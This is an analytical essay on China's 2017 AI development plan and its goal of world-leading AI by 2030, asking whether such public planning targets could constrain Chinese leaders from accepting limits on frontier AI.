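# China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030

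## What a public goal is in Chinese planning, and how it could tie leaders' hands

In July 2017 China's State Council, the cabinet that runs the central government under Communist Party leadership, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Its three steps end in 2020, 2025 and 2030, and the third is for China's AI to reach world-leading levels. Chinese leaders set dated goals for many things, including energy use, farmland and pensions. Unlike most of these, the 2030 goal is about China's rank among countries. Can a dated public promise to lead in AI make a government less free to accept limits on AI?

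A frontier limit is an agreed restriction on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. Governments could agree to cap how capable models can be, to slow development together for a period, or to require developers to test a model before releasing it or training it further. A narrower agreement would ban certain uses without restricting development, such as letting a model decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

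### The price of backing down

The best-known version of the idea that public statements can bind a leader comes from the study of international crises. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which either leader can attack, back down or escalate at any point. A leader who backs down suffers what Fearon called audience costs, the political damage at home from going back on a public stand. These costs grow the longer the public confrontation lasts.

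Suppose a president and a neighbouring state both claim an island. Giving it up would be a loss of 10 to her, in units of whatever she cares about, and fighting a war over it a loss of 15, so if she has said nothing in public she will give it up rather than fight. Now suppose she threatens on television to use the army if the neighbour lands troops, and the neighbour lands them anyway. If she backs down, she loses the island and also some standing at home, as newspapers call her weak and her party starts looking for another candidate. If the lost standing counts as 3, backing down is a loss of 13, still less than war, so she backs down. Had she repeated the threat for another month, the lost standing might have grown to 8. Backing down would then have been a loss of 18 and war the smaller loss, even though the island and the armies were the same.

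The neighbour can also judge how much dropping the threat would hurt the leader at home, and he learns more from the threat when dropping it would hurt her more. In Fearon's model, this is how leaders find out whether a rival would rather fight than settle. Publicly visible measures of military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, and relative audience costs determine which side is more likely to back down. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy, is always less likely to do so. On that reasoning, a Chinese leader should find it easier than an American one to drop a promise, though later scholars have disputed this difference between regimes, and some have tested it in experiments with Chinese respondents.

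A development goal lacks most of the features that tie a leader's hands in the island story. It names no opponent who could test the promise by landing troops. The date is also far off. A goal set in 2017 for 2030 cannot be missed for thirteen years, so a government that quietly stops working towards it in the ninth year may face no penalty that year. And the government that set the goal also judges the result. A 2026 statute makes this explicit for the five-year plans, the national programmes for the economy and society. The State Council organises the evaluation at the midpoint and again at the end, and sends each report to the Party centre for its agreement before the legislature sees it (Wei 2026, *Law on National Development Plans*). There is no agreed yardstick for "world-leading", so a government could declare success on a measure of its own choosing.

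In Fearon's terms, a development goal is a weak commitment by itself. It could still bind leaders if enough people at home gained a stake in it and could punish a leader for abandoning it.

### Who could punish a Chinese leader

The Party elite can punish a leader most severely. Members of the Politburo and the Central Committee, along with senior generals, can withhold support for the leader's other policies, bring up a broken promise in a succession struggle and, in the extreme case, remove the leader. They also know best how seriously the leadership took a given goal. They would presumably be less troubled if the leader abandoned a slogan than if China lost something they thought was within its reach.

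Ministries and provinces cannot remove a leader, but they carry out policy and can do it badly, by bargaining, delaying and misreporting. *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China* (2020), a study of the energy and carbon targets that Beijing sets for lower governments, links shirking and faked performance data to local officials' resentment of how their superiors divide the targets. Ministries and provinces also gain an interest in a goal once it brings them money and posts. In *Taming Cycles*, Chang, Wang and Xiong found that local governments raise their growth targets quickly in a boom and lower them slowly in a slowdown. Public targets in China therefore seem easier to raise than to cut, although an annual growth figure that superiors use to motivate subordinates is very different from a place in a world ranking.

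Firms and investors can hold back money, move staff abroad or lobby. Officials do use plans to court them. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported a legislative official's view that the 2026 planning law would provide stable expectations for private capital, including foreign investment. A company that has hired engineers and built data centres because of a national goal would lose out if leaders reversed it, and would probably complain in private.

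Nationalist citizens cannot vote leaders out, but they can criticise them online, boycott foreign goods and, rarely, protest in the streets. Censors can weaken most of this or allow it. Public anger matters most when leaders' rivals inside the Party can use it.

Foreign governments also read the plans. China Daily (2026) described the five-year plans as a window for the international community. These governments can respond to an ambitious goal with export controls, or discount Beijing's later promises if it drops an earlier one. But a government that wants limits on frontier AI would welcome a Chinese retreat from the 2030 goal, so foreign pressure mostly works against the goal.

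### Which documents carry weight

How much any of these audiences has riding on a goal depends partly on where the goal appears. Chinese authorities issue an enormous number of plans. Heilmann and Melton (2013), in *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, put the number of national "special plans", thematic programmes that cut across ministries, at roughly 160 for 2006 to 2010 alone. The main documents rank as follows, from the top:

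1. The Party congress report, which the Party's general secretary delivers every five years and which sets the general line.
2. Decisions and recommendations of the Central Committee, which meets between congresses. In the autumn before a five-year plan begins, it approves brief guidelines for that plan.
3. The five-year plan itself, formally an "outline", which the State Council drafts from those guidelines and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves the following March.
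4. State Council notices, through which the cabinet instructs ministries and provinces. The 2017 AI plan is one of these.
5. Ministry plans, which turn the higher documents into projects, budgets and deadlines.

On 12 March 2026 the legislature passed the National Development Planning Law and approved the fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). To change a five-year plan now, Wei writes, the State Council must propose the change, the Party centre must agree to it, the legislature's standing committee must approve it, and the government must publish it and report it to the next full session. National plans for particular sectors must follow the five-year plan in their main goals.

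The law covers only the five-year plan and any long-range objectives written into it, so it does not cover the 2017 AI plan. The State Council issued that plan as a notice, and could presumably revise it or let it lapse without a vote in the legislature.

The law seems to tie the hands of local governments and ministries more than those of the Party centre. Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, has said that one of its aims is to keep short-term economic cycles and changes of personnel from easily altering long-term priorities. China Policy's *National Development Planning Law*, which reports his remarks, describes the law as part of a longer effort to take discretion away from local governments and ministries. The Party centre gives its consent before any change reaches the legislators, who have no procedural way to force a plan on a leadership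 that has lost interest in it.

Planning does constrain top leaders in one way, which Heilmann and Melton call plan lock-in. They point out that five-year plans start in the middle of a leadership's term, so new leaders inherit their predecessors' plan for three full years and cannot openly discard its goals. So far, lock-in could not have applied to the 2017 plan, because Xi Jinping has led the Party since before the State Council issued it.

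A plan's formal rank is also only a rough guide to how binding it is. According to Heilmann and Melton, lower levels of government treat as commands only those parts of a plan that Party documents confirm and emphasise. Naughton (2022) points to funding as well. As plans multiplied, planners began to mark certain special plans as "priority", and these seem to come with a larger budget commitment from above and therefore to bind the agencies that must carry them out. A goal in a State Council notice can thus become more binding over the years if Party documents repeat it and it receives funding, or less binding even if nobody cancels it.

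### Binding and expected targets

Chinese plans contain two official kinds of numerical target, binding and expected. The government is responsible for meeting binding targets. Expected targets, which Heilmann and Melton call indicative, are results that the government hopes for and leaves mainly to the market. Planners introduced binding targets in the plan for 2006 to 2010, after the previous plan's vaguely defined environmental targets had gone largely unenforced, and addressed them to government bodies as a "government promise". The number of binding targets rose from 8 of 22 in that plan to 16 of 27 in the next.

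The binding targets covered population, energy use, farmland, pollution and pensions. Economic growth was an expected target, and so, in both plans, was research and development spending as a share of the economy, one of the targets closest to technological leadership. Results could differ widely from expected targets. China Daily (2006) reported that in 2000 the planners had forecast growth of 7 per cent a year until 2005. Growth averaged more than 9 per cent, and coal output was nearly double the forecast.

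A binding target works differently, and the best-documented case is energy. The 2006 plan called for a 20 per cent cut in energy use per unit of output by 2010. Guangdong province had already written 13 per cent into its own plan, arguing that its industry was modern and further savings would be expensive. The State Council and its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, made it accept 16. Shanghai had proposed 15 per cent but went up to 20 after the commission objected, and had to find more money in its budget. Provinces then divided their quotas among cities and individual enterprises, and the quotas went into local officials' performance reviews. Some signed contracts under which a leading official who missed the target could lose promotion and other benefits. Most of the basic administrative tools were not ready until late 2008, but the country still came close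 to the 20 per cent, according to outside evaluations reported by Heilmann and Melton.

They don't claim that every target works like this. An official may be scored on as many as forty targets, but knows that a handful decide the evaluation and can safely ignore most of the rest. Historically the hard targets were growth, population control and social stability, and energy joined them because Premier Wen Jiabao kept insisting on it. Superiors can also show favouritism in the scoring. *The Return of Planning in China* (2013), a comment on their article, agrees that planning has become interwoven with the evaluation of officials, but suggests that its revival may have distorted markets and reduced efficiency.

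Mayors answer to the province and governors to Beijing, but nobody scores the general secretary. The 2026 law keeps to this pattern by making a plan's results an important reference for judging regions and departments. The system can still make many officials' careers depend on a goal, so that they would rather not see it changed halfway. To do this, planners need a quantity they can divide. The commission could give Guangdong its 16 per cent target, but it could not divide "world-leading levels" among the provinces.

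## July 2017: what the plan promised for 2020, 2025 and 2030

### How the plan came about

The State Council dated the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan 8 July 2017 and published it on 20 July. The next day Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told reporters that the plan originated in July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and other senior academicians proposed a major national AI programme (State Council Information Office, 2017). The central leadership quickly accepted the proposal. Vice-Premier Liu Yandong oversaw the drafting by the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Several hundred experts took part, some of them from companies.

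Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued that the internet, cheap sensors and big data had changed the conditions for AI so much that the field was entering a new stage. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an early study from Oxford, reports that in February 2017 the government added an academy proposal called "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to its list of science megaprojects, which are long research programmes with substantial state funding. Li called the AI project the sixteenth on a list named "Science and Technology Innovation 2030". The research project and the 2030 date were therefore partly in place before the plan.

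Accounts from outside the government give more credit to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at Go, a game that began in China. Ding reports that two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Axios reported in *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) that Beijing blocked live coverage when AlphaGo went on to beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player who was then the world's best. Li did not mention AlphaGo in his account of the drafting, but the academicians made their proposal four months after Lee's defeat, so both accounts could well be right.

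China had AI policies before the 2017 plan. In 2016 four agencies issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, which aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of yuan. The American think tank CSET, which translated it, describes it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. A robotics plan from the same year set a goal of 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. The State Council had also put AI sixth among 69 tasks in its programme for emerging industries, and the city of Tianjin announced a 5-billion-dollar AI fund a month before the 2017 plan came out. In Ding's view, the 2017 plan formalised a priority that was already widely known.

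The State Council alone issued the plan, as Document No. 35 of 2017. Although the Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), cites the requirements of both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council in its opening paragraph, the Central Committee did not sign it. But the plan had stronger political backing than its formal rank suggests. Li said that the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, and the State Council's executive meeting had both approved it. A later cabinet would presumably need the Standing Committee's consent to replace the plan.

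### Three steps, six figures

The plan's goals fall into three steps, each with a level of technology, two industry figures and a promise about rules:

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and application in step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some fields |
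| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technology and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and application world-leading overall; China the primary, or a major, AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | Fuller system of laws, norms and policies |

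The yuan figures are the only quantities in the goals. The later task lists include a few technical numbers, such as billions of entries for a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them), but nobody could use those to tell which country was ahead. The plan labels none of the targets binding or expected.

Even the yuan figures are inexact, because the plan defines neither the core AI industry nor the related industries. Ding thought the best guide was the 2016 "Internet Plus" plan, which counted general-purpose technologies such as deep learning, chips, sensors and computer vision as core, but not smart cars, wearable devices or robots. He also argued that the Chinese word for "scale" here means gross output, which includes sales from one firm to another. Suppose a chip company sells a face-recognition chip for 100 yuan to a camera maker, which sells the finished camera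 for 300. If both count as AI firms, the industry's gross output is 400 yuan, although the final customer paid only 300. Moving the camera maker from the related industries into the core would raise the core figure even if production stayed the same.

The plan's targets required the fastest growth in the years to 2020. Ding compared the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan with a market researcher's forecast that China's AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. To meet the target, the industry would have had to more than double its output every year. After that, growth of about 22 per cent a year would be enough to meet the 2025 target, and about 20 per cent a year to meet the 2030 one. Ding acknowledged that the State Council may have started from a higher estimate, in which case the growth needed by 2020 would have been smaller.

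These figures are all for China alone. If China's core AI industry passed 1 trillion yuan in 2030 and America's were three times as large, China would have met the numerical target and still be behind. Ding compared the 2025 target, worth about 60 billion dollars, with forecasts of the global AI market that year collected by McKinsey, which ranged from 644 million to 126 billion dollars. The target was ambitious by the standards of 2017, but the forecasts varied so widely that it is hard to say how ambitious.

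The plan set no measure for its promise about rank, and the government was already describing China's present position in the same terms. The plan's survey of where China stood in 2017 called the country's speech and image recognition world-leading, without naming a test or a ranking, but admitted wide gaps in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. One of the goals for 2020 was for the AI industry's competitiveness to enter the first group of countries. At the briefing, a day after publication, Li told a reporter that China was already in the world's first tier. He was speaking of China's AI in general, not only its industry, but he came close to saying that the 2020 goal had already been met.

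To measure the gap, Ding built an index that estimated each country's share of the world's AI potential from its hardware, data, research and commercial activity. The United States scored 33 and China 17, with China behind on everything except data. Weighting data more than four times as heavily as each of the other factors would have put China level or ahead. Ding presented the index as a first attempt with rough proxies.

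The drafters were also thinking of a different kind of AI from the large general models that limits on frontier AI would now cover. Li explained that "new generation" meant AI built mainly on big data, with some inspiration from brain science. He said that international opinion generally did not expect strong AI, close to human intelligence, until around 2050. General AI does appear in the plan, as one research topic in a box on theory. But the government expected strong AI twenty years after its deadline, so it was probably not promising in 2017 to win a race to it by 2030.

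### "The primary centre" or "a major centre"

Most English readers know the 2030 goal from *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), which says China's AI theories, technologies and applications should reach world-leading levels, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center". The Chinese sentence includes 总体 (*zongti*), "overall" or "on the whole", which the translation omits. It also describes the future centre as 主要 (*zhuyao*), which can mean either "main" or "major". Chinese has no articles, so the grammar leaves open whether China would be "the" centre or "a" centre. Li read out the same wording at the briefing, according to the transcript on the government's website, gov.cn.

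Other English versions vary. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs also dropped "overall" from its translation, the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), but chose "the major artificial intelligence innovation center". The China Justice Observer (2017), a legal website, kept the word, writing that China's AI "will generally be world-leading". The OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in its policy database, uses "primary", and Axios used "premier". Global Trade Alert (2017), which tracks trade measures, reported a goal of being the "unquestioned world leader", which the Chinese text does not support. The government's own English summary, the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), was the mildest, with "a global innovation center in this field".

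The rest of the plan contains evidence for both readings of 主要. It uses the word for "the world's major developed countries", a group of several, and for the single "main driving force" of China's industrial upgrading. The details under the 2030 goal are also mixed. China is to have "important" influence in international AI research, which is a modest description of the world's single leading centre, but it is also to occupy the commanding heights of AI technology, which suggests a more dominant position. On balance the wording seems to favour "a major" slightly, because the phrase about developed countries has the same form and the government's English summary uses that reading. However, experienced translators chose "primary", and Ding described the third step as "achieving primacy".

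If the goal is to be the primary centre, China would have to overtake the United States, whereas both countries could be major centres. If the two governments agreed to freeze their best models at the present level while the American ones were ahead, Chinese officials could hardly become the primary centre in the way they had promised. The same freeze would do much less damage to a goal of being a major centre.

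The English translations also change the promise by omitting "overall." In the plan, "some" technologies and applications are to be world-leading by 2025, and AI "overall" by 2030. The word marks the step from a partial lead to a general one and leaves room for exceptions. Officials could say that China led overall while admitting that it still lagged in advanced chips. Without the word, readers would see a promise to lead in theory, technology and applications alike.

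Li insisted that the plan was not meant to challenge any country. According to Zhang (2017), in *Push for AI to strengthen global links*, a report in the state-owned China Daily, he also welcomed companies such as Google and Amazon to open research centres in China. But the plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition, in which China should build a first-mover advantage and keep the strategic initiative. It includes national defence in both the 2025 and the 2030 steps and has a separate section on AI for military command, war-gaming and equipment. Rivalry was clearly part of the plan, even if the 2030 step allows for more than one centre.

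### Offices, money and follow-up plans

The plan's closing chapters put an existing leading group on science and technology reform in charge of coordination, with a new office in the science ministry to push the work forward and a committee of experts to advise. Officials were to divide the tasks among responsible bodies and evaluate progress every year and at midterm. The plan used a favourite Party phrase about carrying one blueprint through to the end, but under the same chapter officials were also to adjust the plan and its projects as the technology changed. Later leaders could quote it either to keep the goals or to revise them.

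The plan also told officials to use old and new media to publicise progress in AI until its healthy development became a consensus across society. Over the years, such a campaign could create a public that expects China to succeed and might object if leaders gave up the goal. But the plan gives officials a standing instruction to guide public opinion, which they could use to prepare people for a change of course.

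The plan's funding chapter includes no spending figure. The state was to make better use of existing money, increase support for basic research and shared technologies, and attract private capital through investment funds and tax breaks, with the market playing the dominant role. But China's 2006 long-term science plan came with funding that Ding put at about 500 billion yuan. If a budget makes a plan binding on lower-level agencies, as Naughton suggests, the research megaproject was arguably more binding than the 2030 goal itself.

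The plan's first readers disagreed about how seriously to take it. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an early comment for the Council on Foreign Relations, called it old-school central planning that read like a manifesto about the future. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, the translators each gave a different view. Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because landing a person on the Moon was one clear objective, while this was a "Santa's list" of wishes with little on how to fulfil them except by spending money. He thought some phrases were there only to calm rival ministries. He did not dismiss the plan, because officials had spent real political capital on drafting it and would put considerable resources into carrying it out. He also thought that China's leaders cared mainly about problems at home, such as the rising health costs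 of an ageing population.

Kania, another of the translators, took the ambition more literally. She expected significant funding and thought that China might surpass the United States. The plan's detail about research topics supports her view, but the funding was still a forecast because the plan commits the government to no amount. Triolo and Webster doubted that a government plan would decide the outcome. They thought private companies, which had the data and could pay for the best researchers, would probably make China a world leader in several applications by 2030 with or without the plan. They also questioned whether one country could lead in AI as a whole, since a system that handles Chinese better than any other may be of little use in another language.

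Triolo and Webster saw the science ministry, whose influence was waning, as the driving force behind the plan. Ding also saw signs that agencies were competing for control. The "Internet Plus" plan had assigned four agencies to develop the AI industry, but the 2017 plan's chapter on implementation named only the science ministry of the four. When the new office opened a few months later, fifteen bodies took part in it. The science ministry was thus responsible for the 2030 goal from the start, but it was not the strongest ministry, and others soon wanted a role.

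In December 2017 the industry ministry (MIIT) published *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划* (2017), a three-year action plan to carry out both the State Council's AI plan and "Made in China 2025", an earlier programme for advanced manufacturing. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as more immediate guidance up to 2020, with some concrete metrics. Ding adds that the ministry brought in thirty leading companies to help develop the indicators, which covered products such as connected cars and service robots. In April 2018 the education ministry followed with an action plan for AI in universities. The State Council had asked for new AI degrees and institutes and more places for master's and doctoral students.

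Provinces and cities also made their own plans. The Zhejiang Provincial Government's *浙江省新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), dated 4 December, runs to 2022 with an outlook to 2030 and aims to make the province an AI innovation hub with global influence. In October 2018 Tianjin promised its AI industry 14 billion dollars, according to Global Trade Alert. The State Council had encouraged local governments to build AI clusters according to their strengths, but had not given Zhejiang or Tianjin a quota.

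The megaproject's 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, sets two stages for the whole project, first running alongside the leaders and then running ahead of them, but again gives no measure for either. It is more precise about a single topic, a neural network modelled on the brain, for which researchers had to build a model with at least about a million neurons. An evaluator could check that figure, but it would not show whether China led the world.

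### The promises of restraint

The plan's opening chapter warns that AI might disrupt employment, law, privacy and even the norms of international relations. It says China must prevent and contain such risks early so that AI develops in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way. The plan's three steps include goals for this, from first rules in some fields by 2020 to a fuller system of laws by 2030, but these goals are as hard to measure as the promise of leadership.

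The plan promises that by 2025 China will be able to assess and control AI's 安全 (*anquan*), a word that covers both safety and security. Creemers and Webster's team translated it as "security", which might make an English reader think of spies and leaks, while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs chose "safety", which might suggest accidents. The chapter on supervision covers both meanings. It calls for research on how AI affects national security and state secrets, and for tests of how risky, uncertain and explainable AI products are.

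Under the chapter's proposals, regulators would oversee AI from algorithm to application, holding designers responsible for their designs and supervising how others used the products. The government would build a test platform across different fields, promote safety certification, and punish firms that misused data or invaded people's privacy. It would pay most attention to jobs in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. China also promised to take an active part in global governance, and named the "alienation" of robots, apparently meaning machines that escape human control, as a problem for countries to study together. Triolo and Webster, who were sceptical about much else, found the attention to rules and ethics unusually far-sighted.

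The plan always puts restraint second to growth, however. Its chapter on law is about rules that "promote" AI development, and its first warning about risk begins with the instruction to develop AI vigorously. Required testing, one kind of limit on frontier AI, would fit the plan easily, since the government had promised to build the means for it. But the plan lists no banned uses, sets no ceiling on AI capabilities, and gives no condition under which developers should stop. The most useful wording for a Chinese leader who wanted limits is in the chapter on supervision, where the government is instructed to keep AI development within a "safe and controllable" range. The plan defines neither that range nor "world-leading".

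## 2017 to 2022: Xi's endorsement, the 2020 step and alarm abroad

Xi Jinping mentioned AI in his report opening the 19th Party Congress, three months after the State Council published its AI plan, but he did not mention the 2030 goal. The congress was an early chance to give the goal more weight, because the report outranks any State Council notice and lower officials take a plan more seriously once Party documents confirm it.

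### What the higher documents kept

At the congress Xi called for the "deep integration" of the internet, big data and AI with the real economy, a term Chinese officials mostly use for factories, farms and other producers rather than finance. Premier Li Keqiang described AI in similar terms in his government work reports, the annual speeches to the legislature on the government's plans for the year. The fourteenth five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025, and Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress in 2022 also cover AI, but none of these texts repeats the 2030 goal.

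| Date | Text | Words on AI | AI goal for 2030? | "World-leading" AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | "world-leading" overall by 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| October 2017 | Xi, 19th Party Congress report | "deep integration" (深度融合) with the real economy | No | No |
| March 2018 | Li Keqiang, work report | "strengthen" research and application (加强) | No | No |
| October 2018 | Xi, Politburo study session | "front ranks" in theory, "high ground" in core technology | No | No |
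| March 2019 | Li Keqiang, work report | "Intelligence Plus" (智能+) for manufacturing | No | No |
| March 2021 | Fourteenth five-year plan | "breakthroughs" in basic theory (突破) | No | No |
| March 2022 | Li Keqiang, work report | "foster and expand" AI and other digital industries (培育壮大) | No | No |
| October 2022 | Xi, 20th Party Congress report | one of several "new growth engines" (新的增长引擎) | No | No |

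The omission is weak evidence in the congress reports, where Xi had to cover everything from the army to pensions. It is stronger evidence in the five-year plan, whose drafters had room for detail. They listed AI first among frontier research fields and added a box of topics, such as specialised chips and open-source software for deep learning. They used the date 2030 for climate policy, asking for a plan to make carbon emissions peak before then. They also set a target for the core industries of the digital economy to reach 10 per cent of GDP by 2025. But none of the five-year plan's twenty main indicators was about AI, although the second step of the 2017 plan was also due in 2025 and included a figure of 400 billion yuan.

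The science ministry also kept using the 2030 date. In 2017 Wang Zhigang, a senior official there, gave an interview to Xinhua that the Chinese news site Huanqiu also carried. When the reporter suggested that the industry widely expected China to leap ahead, Wang repeated the plan's admission that China still lagged behind the leading countries overall, and set out the three steps towards 2030. A 2020 ministry call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, invited researchers to apply for 22 tasks under the AI megaproject, with the stated purpose of carrying out the 2017 plan. The central government offered 560 million yuan, about 80 million dollars, and applicants working on shared technologies or applications had to find at least two yuan elsewhere for each yuan of central funding. The sum was small for a country that aimed to lead the world, though it covered only one year's call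 in one programme.

### Xi's speech of October 2018

Xi came closest to adopting the goal on 31 October 2018, when the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions the Party's top leaders hear an expert lecture, then Xi gives a speech that sets the official line. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's introduction to its translation of Xinhua's report, says their other uses include signalling to lower officials and building consensus among the leaders. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, gave the lecture, so the Politburo almost certainly knew the plan's targets.

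According to the published account, Xi wanted China to be in the "front ranks" of AI theory and to hold the "high ground" in core technology. His phrase for the high ground, 制高点, also appears in the 2030 step of the State Council's plan, whose translators rendered it as "commanding heights". But he did not name the plan, mention the year 2030 or call for China to be world-leading.

Xinhua published a summary, not a transcript, so Xi may have mentioned the 2030 date in the room, but officials elsewhere could follow only what Xinhua printed. If he left it out, he may have done so because a dated promise to lead the world in AI would have been awkward when Washington had begun imposing tariffs on Chinese goods that summer and American negotiators were attacking Made in China 2025, the earlier manufacturing programme. He may also have seen his job as setting a direction and left the numbers to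 the cabinet.

Xi lent the goal his own authority and gave a reason for it. He said AI had a "lead goose" effect, like the bird that the rest of a flock follows. Developing it quickly, he said, would help China seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution and gain the initiative in global competition. He asked scientists to enter the "no man's land" beyond the existing frontier and wanted core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". He told leading officials at every level to study AI. He also spent much of the speech on uses of AI in schools, hospitals, transport, government offices and policing, and asked for research on its legal and ethical problems to keep it secure, reliable and controllable.

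This left Xi less exposed than the State Council, because several countries can be in the front ranks at once and he had set no deadline. If he later agreed to slow the development of the most capable models, he would not be breaking a dated promise of his own, but he would have to explain to the Politburo why he was slowing something he had described to it as the way to win the initiative from other countries.

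Local officials soon repeated Xi's phrases. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary and later premier, urged the city to make full use of the "lead goose effect" when he opened its AI conference in July 2021, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Global experts in the field of artificial intelligence gathered in Shanghai today!* (2021). That December, the commission opened Shanghai's AI industry plan with the same phrase. It named the city's own five-year plan and manufacturing plan as the basis for the AI plan, not the State Council's 2017 notice.

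Provinces and cities issued 259 policies touching on AI in 2018 and 276 in 2019, according to a count by the economist Liu Gang reported in 重庆科技报 (2020), a Chongqing science newspaper. The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until April 2025, as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes.

### Whether China met the 2020 step

The central government does not seem to have published a formal assessment of the first step, although the plan required officials to evaluate progress every year. The only numerical target was a core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan.

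China's State Council (2021) reported on its website that the Chinese AI industry reached about 43.4 billion dollars in 2020, up 15 per cent in a year, out of a world total of 156.5 billion. The estimate came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. At that year's exchange rate this is roughly 300 billion yuan, twice the target. The same growth rate implies about 260 billion yuan for 2019, so on this measure China had passed the target at least a year early. But the institute did not say that its figure covered only the core industry, as the target did.

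Private estimates were much lower. The consultancy Deloitte (2021) forecast 205.8 billion yuan for 2021 after growth of 30 per cent, which implies about 158 billion for 2020, just over the 150 billion target. However, Deloitte labelled its forecast as the core industry in the heading and as the AI market in the sentence below. *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020), by the Chinese market research firm iiMedia Research, put the core industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019. If that was right, the industry would have had to almost triple within a year to reach 150 billion. The firm still expected more than 1 trillion yuan in 2030, the same figure as the government's target, which would take growth of about 31 per cent a year for eleven years. It may have adopted the target as its forecast.

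China therefore met the numerical target easily, narrowly or not at all, depending on who counted and what they counted as AI. Because there was no official definition, the government could have defended any of these conclusions.

The plan's aim for technology to be in step with the world's advanced level is harder to check, because it can refer to papers, products or the best single system. In December 2019 the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2019) published a special issue for the industry ministry's annual conference, with the headline that some Chinese AI technologies had "begun to lead". Its evidence included speech recognition that was over 97 per cent accurate at companies such as Baidu and iFlytek, and a Tsinghua University chip that it called a thousand times more efficient than existing graphics processors. Leading in some technologies was the goal for 2025, so by the newspaper's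 account China was five years ahead of schedule. But the State Council had already called Chinese speech recognition world-leading in the 2017 plan.

Tsinghua University researchers were more measured in *人工智能发展报告 2020* (2020), a review of the decade's research. They put China close behind the United States in more than ten subfields, including machine learning and chip technology, and ahead in the number of papers on multimedia and the internet of things. They thought China still had to catch up in robotics, computer graphics and the theory of computation. Chinese companies were also winning contests by then. 重庆科技报 reported that in 2020 Alibaba scored 84.1 in a well-known test of tracing moving objects in video, on which no team had previously passed 80.

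Americans made similar assessments. In March 2021 the chairman and vice-chairman of a US government commission called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". By that description, China had roughly completed the 2020 step and part of the 2025 step. But the commission also noted that the leading indexes still generally ranked the United States ahead. Most of these judgements were about image and speech recognition, research papers and products, so they were of little help in comparing the two countries in large general language models, which OpenAI's GPT-3 had made prominent only in mid-2020.

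### How the goal became famous abroad

English readers had a full translation of the plan within two weeks of its release in July 2017. Xi's speech the following year was less accessible to them because, as DigiChina noted, Chinese official media reported it in considerably less detail in English than in Chinese. Many foreigners therefore knew China's AI policy mainly through the 2017 plan, with its 2030 deadline.

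Eric Schmidt probably did the most to publicize the goal in Washington. He was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and head of an advisory board to the Pentagon. In a November 2017 talk, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (Schmidt, 2017), he said he had read the plan and called it "pretty simple". He said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025 and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, and added that the Chinese government had said so itself.

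Schmidt summarized the plan's first date fairly, but not the other two. The plan calls for some technologies and applications to be world-leading by 2025, which does not amount to being better than the United States. It calls for China's industry to reach a world-leading level by 2030, and that step mentions neither domination nor any rival country. Schmidt's own forecast was also much milder than his paraphrase. Asked where things would stand in five years, he said the two countries might be at about the same level, and that it was hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

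Schmidt's paraphrase of the Chinese timetable spread further than his own forecast. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the paraphrase as his prediction. Washington Examiner's *Google*, a news story about the talk, attributed the ambition to China's military and listed overtaking American capabilities as early as 2020 among Beijing's aims. A month later, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the think tank that had hosted Schmidt, gave 2025 as China's announced date for leading the world.

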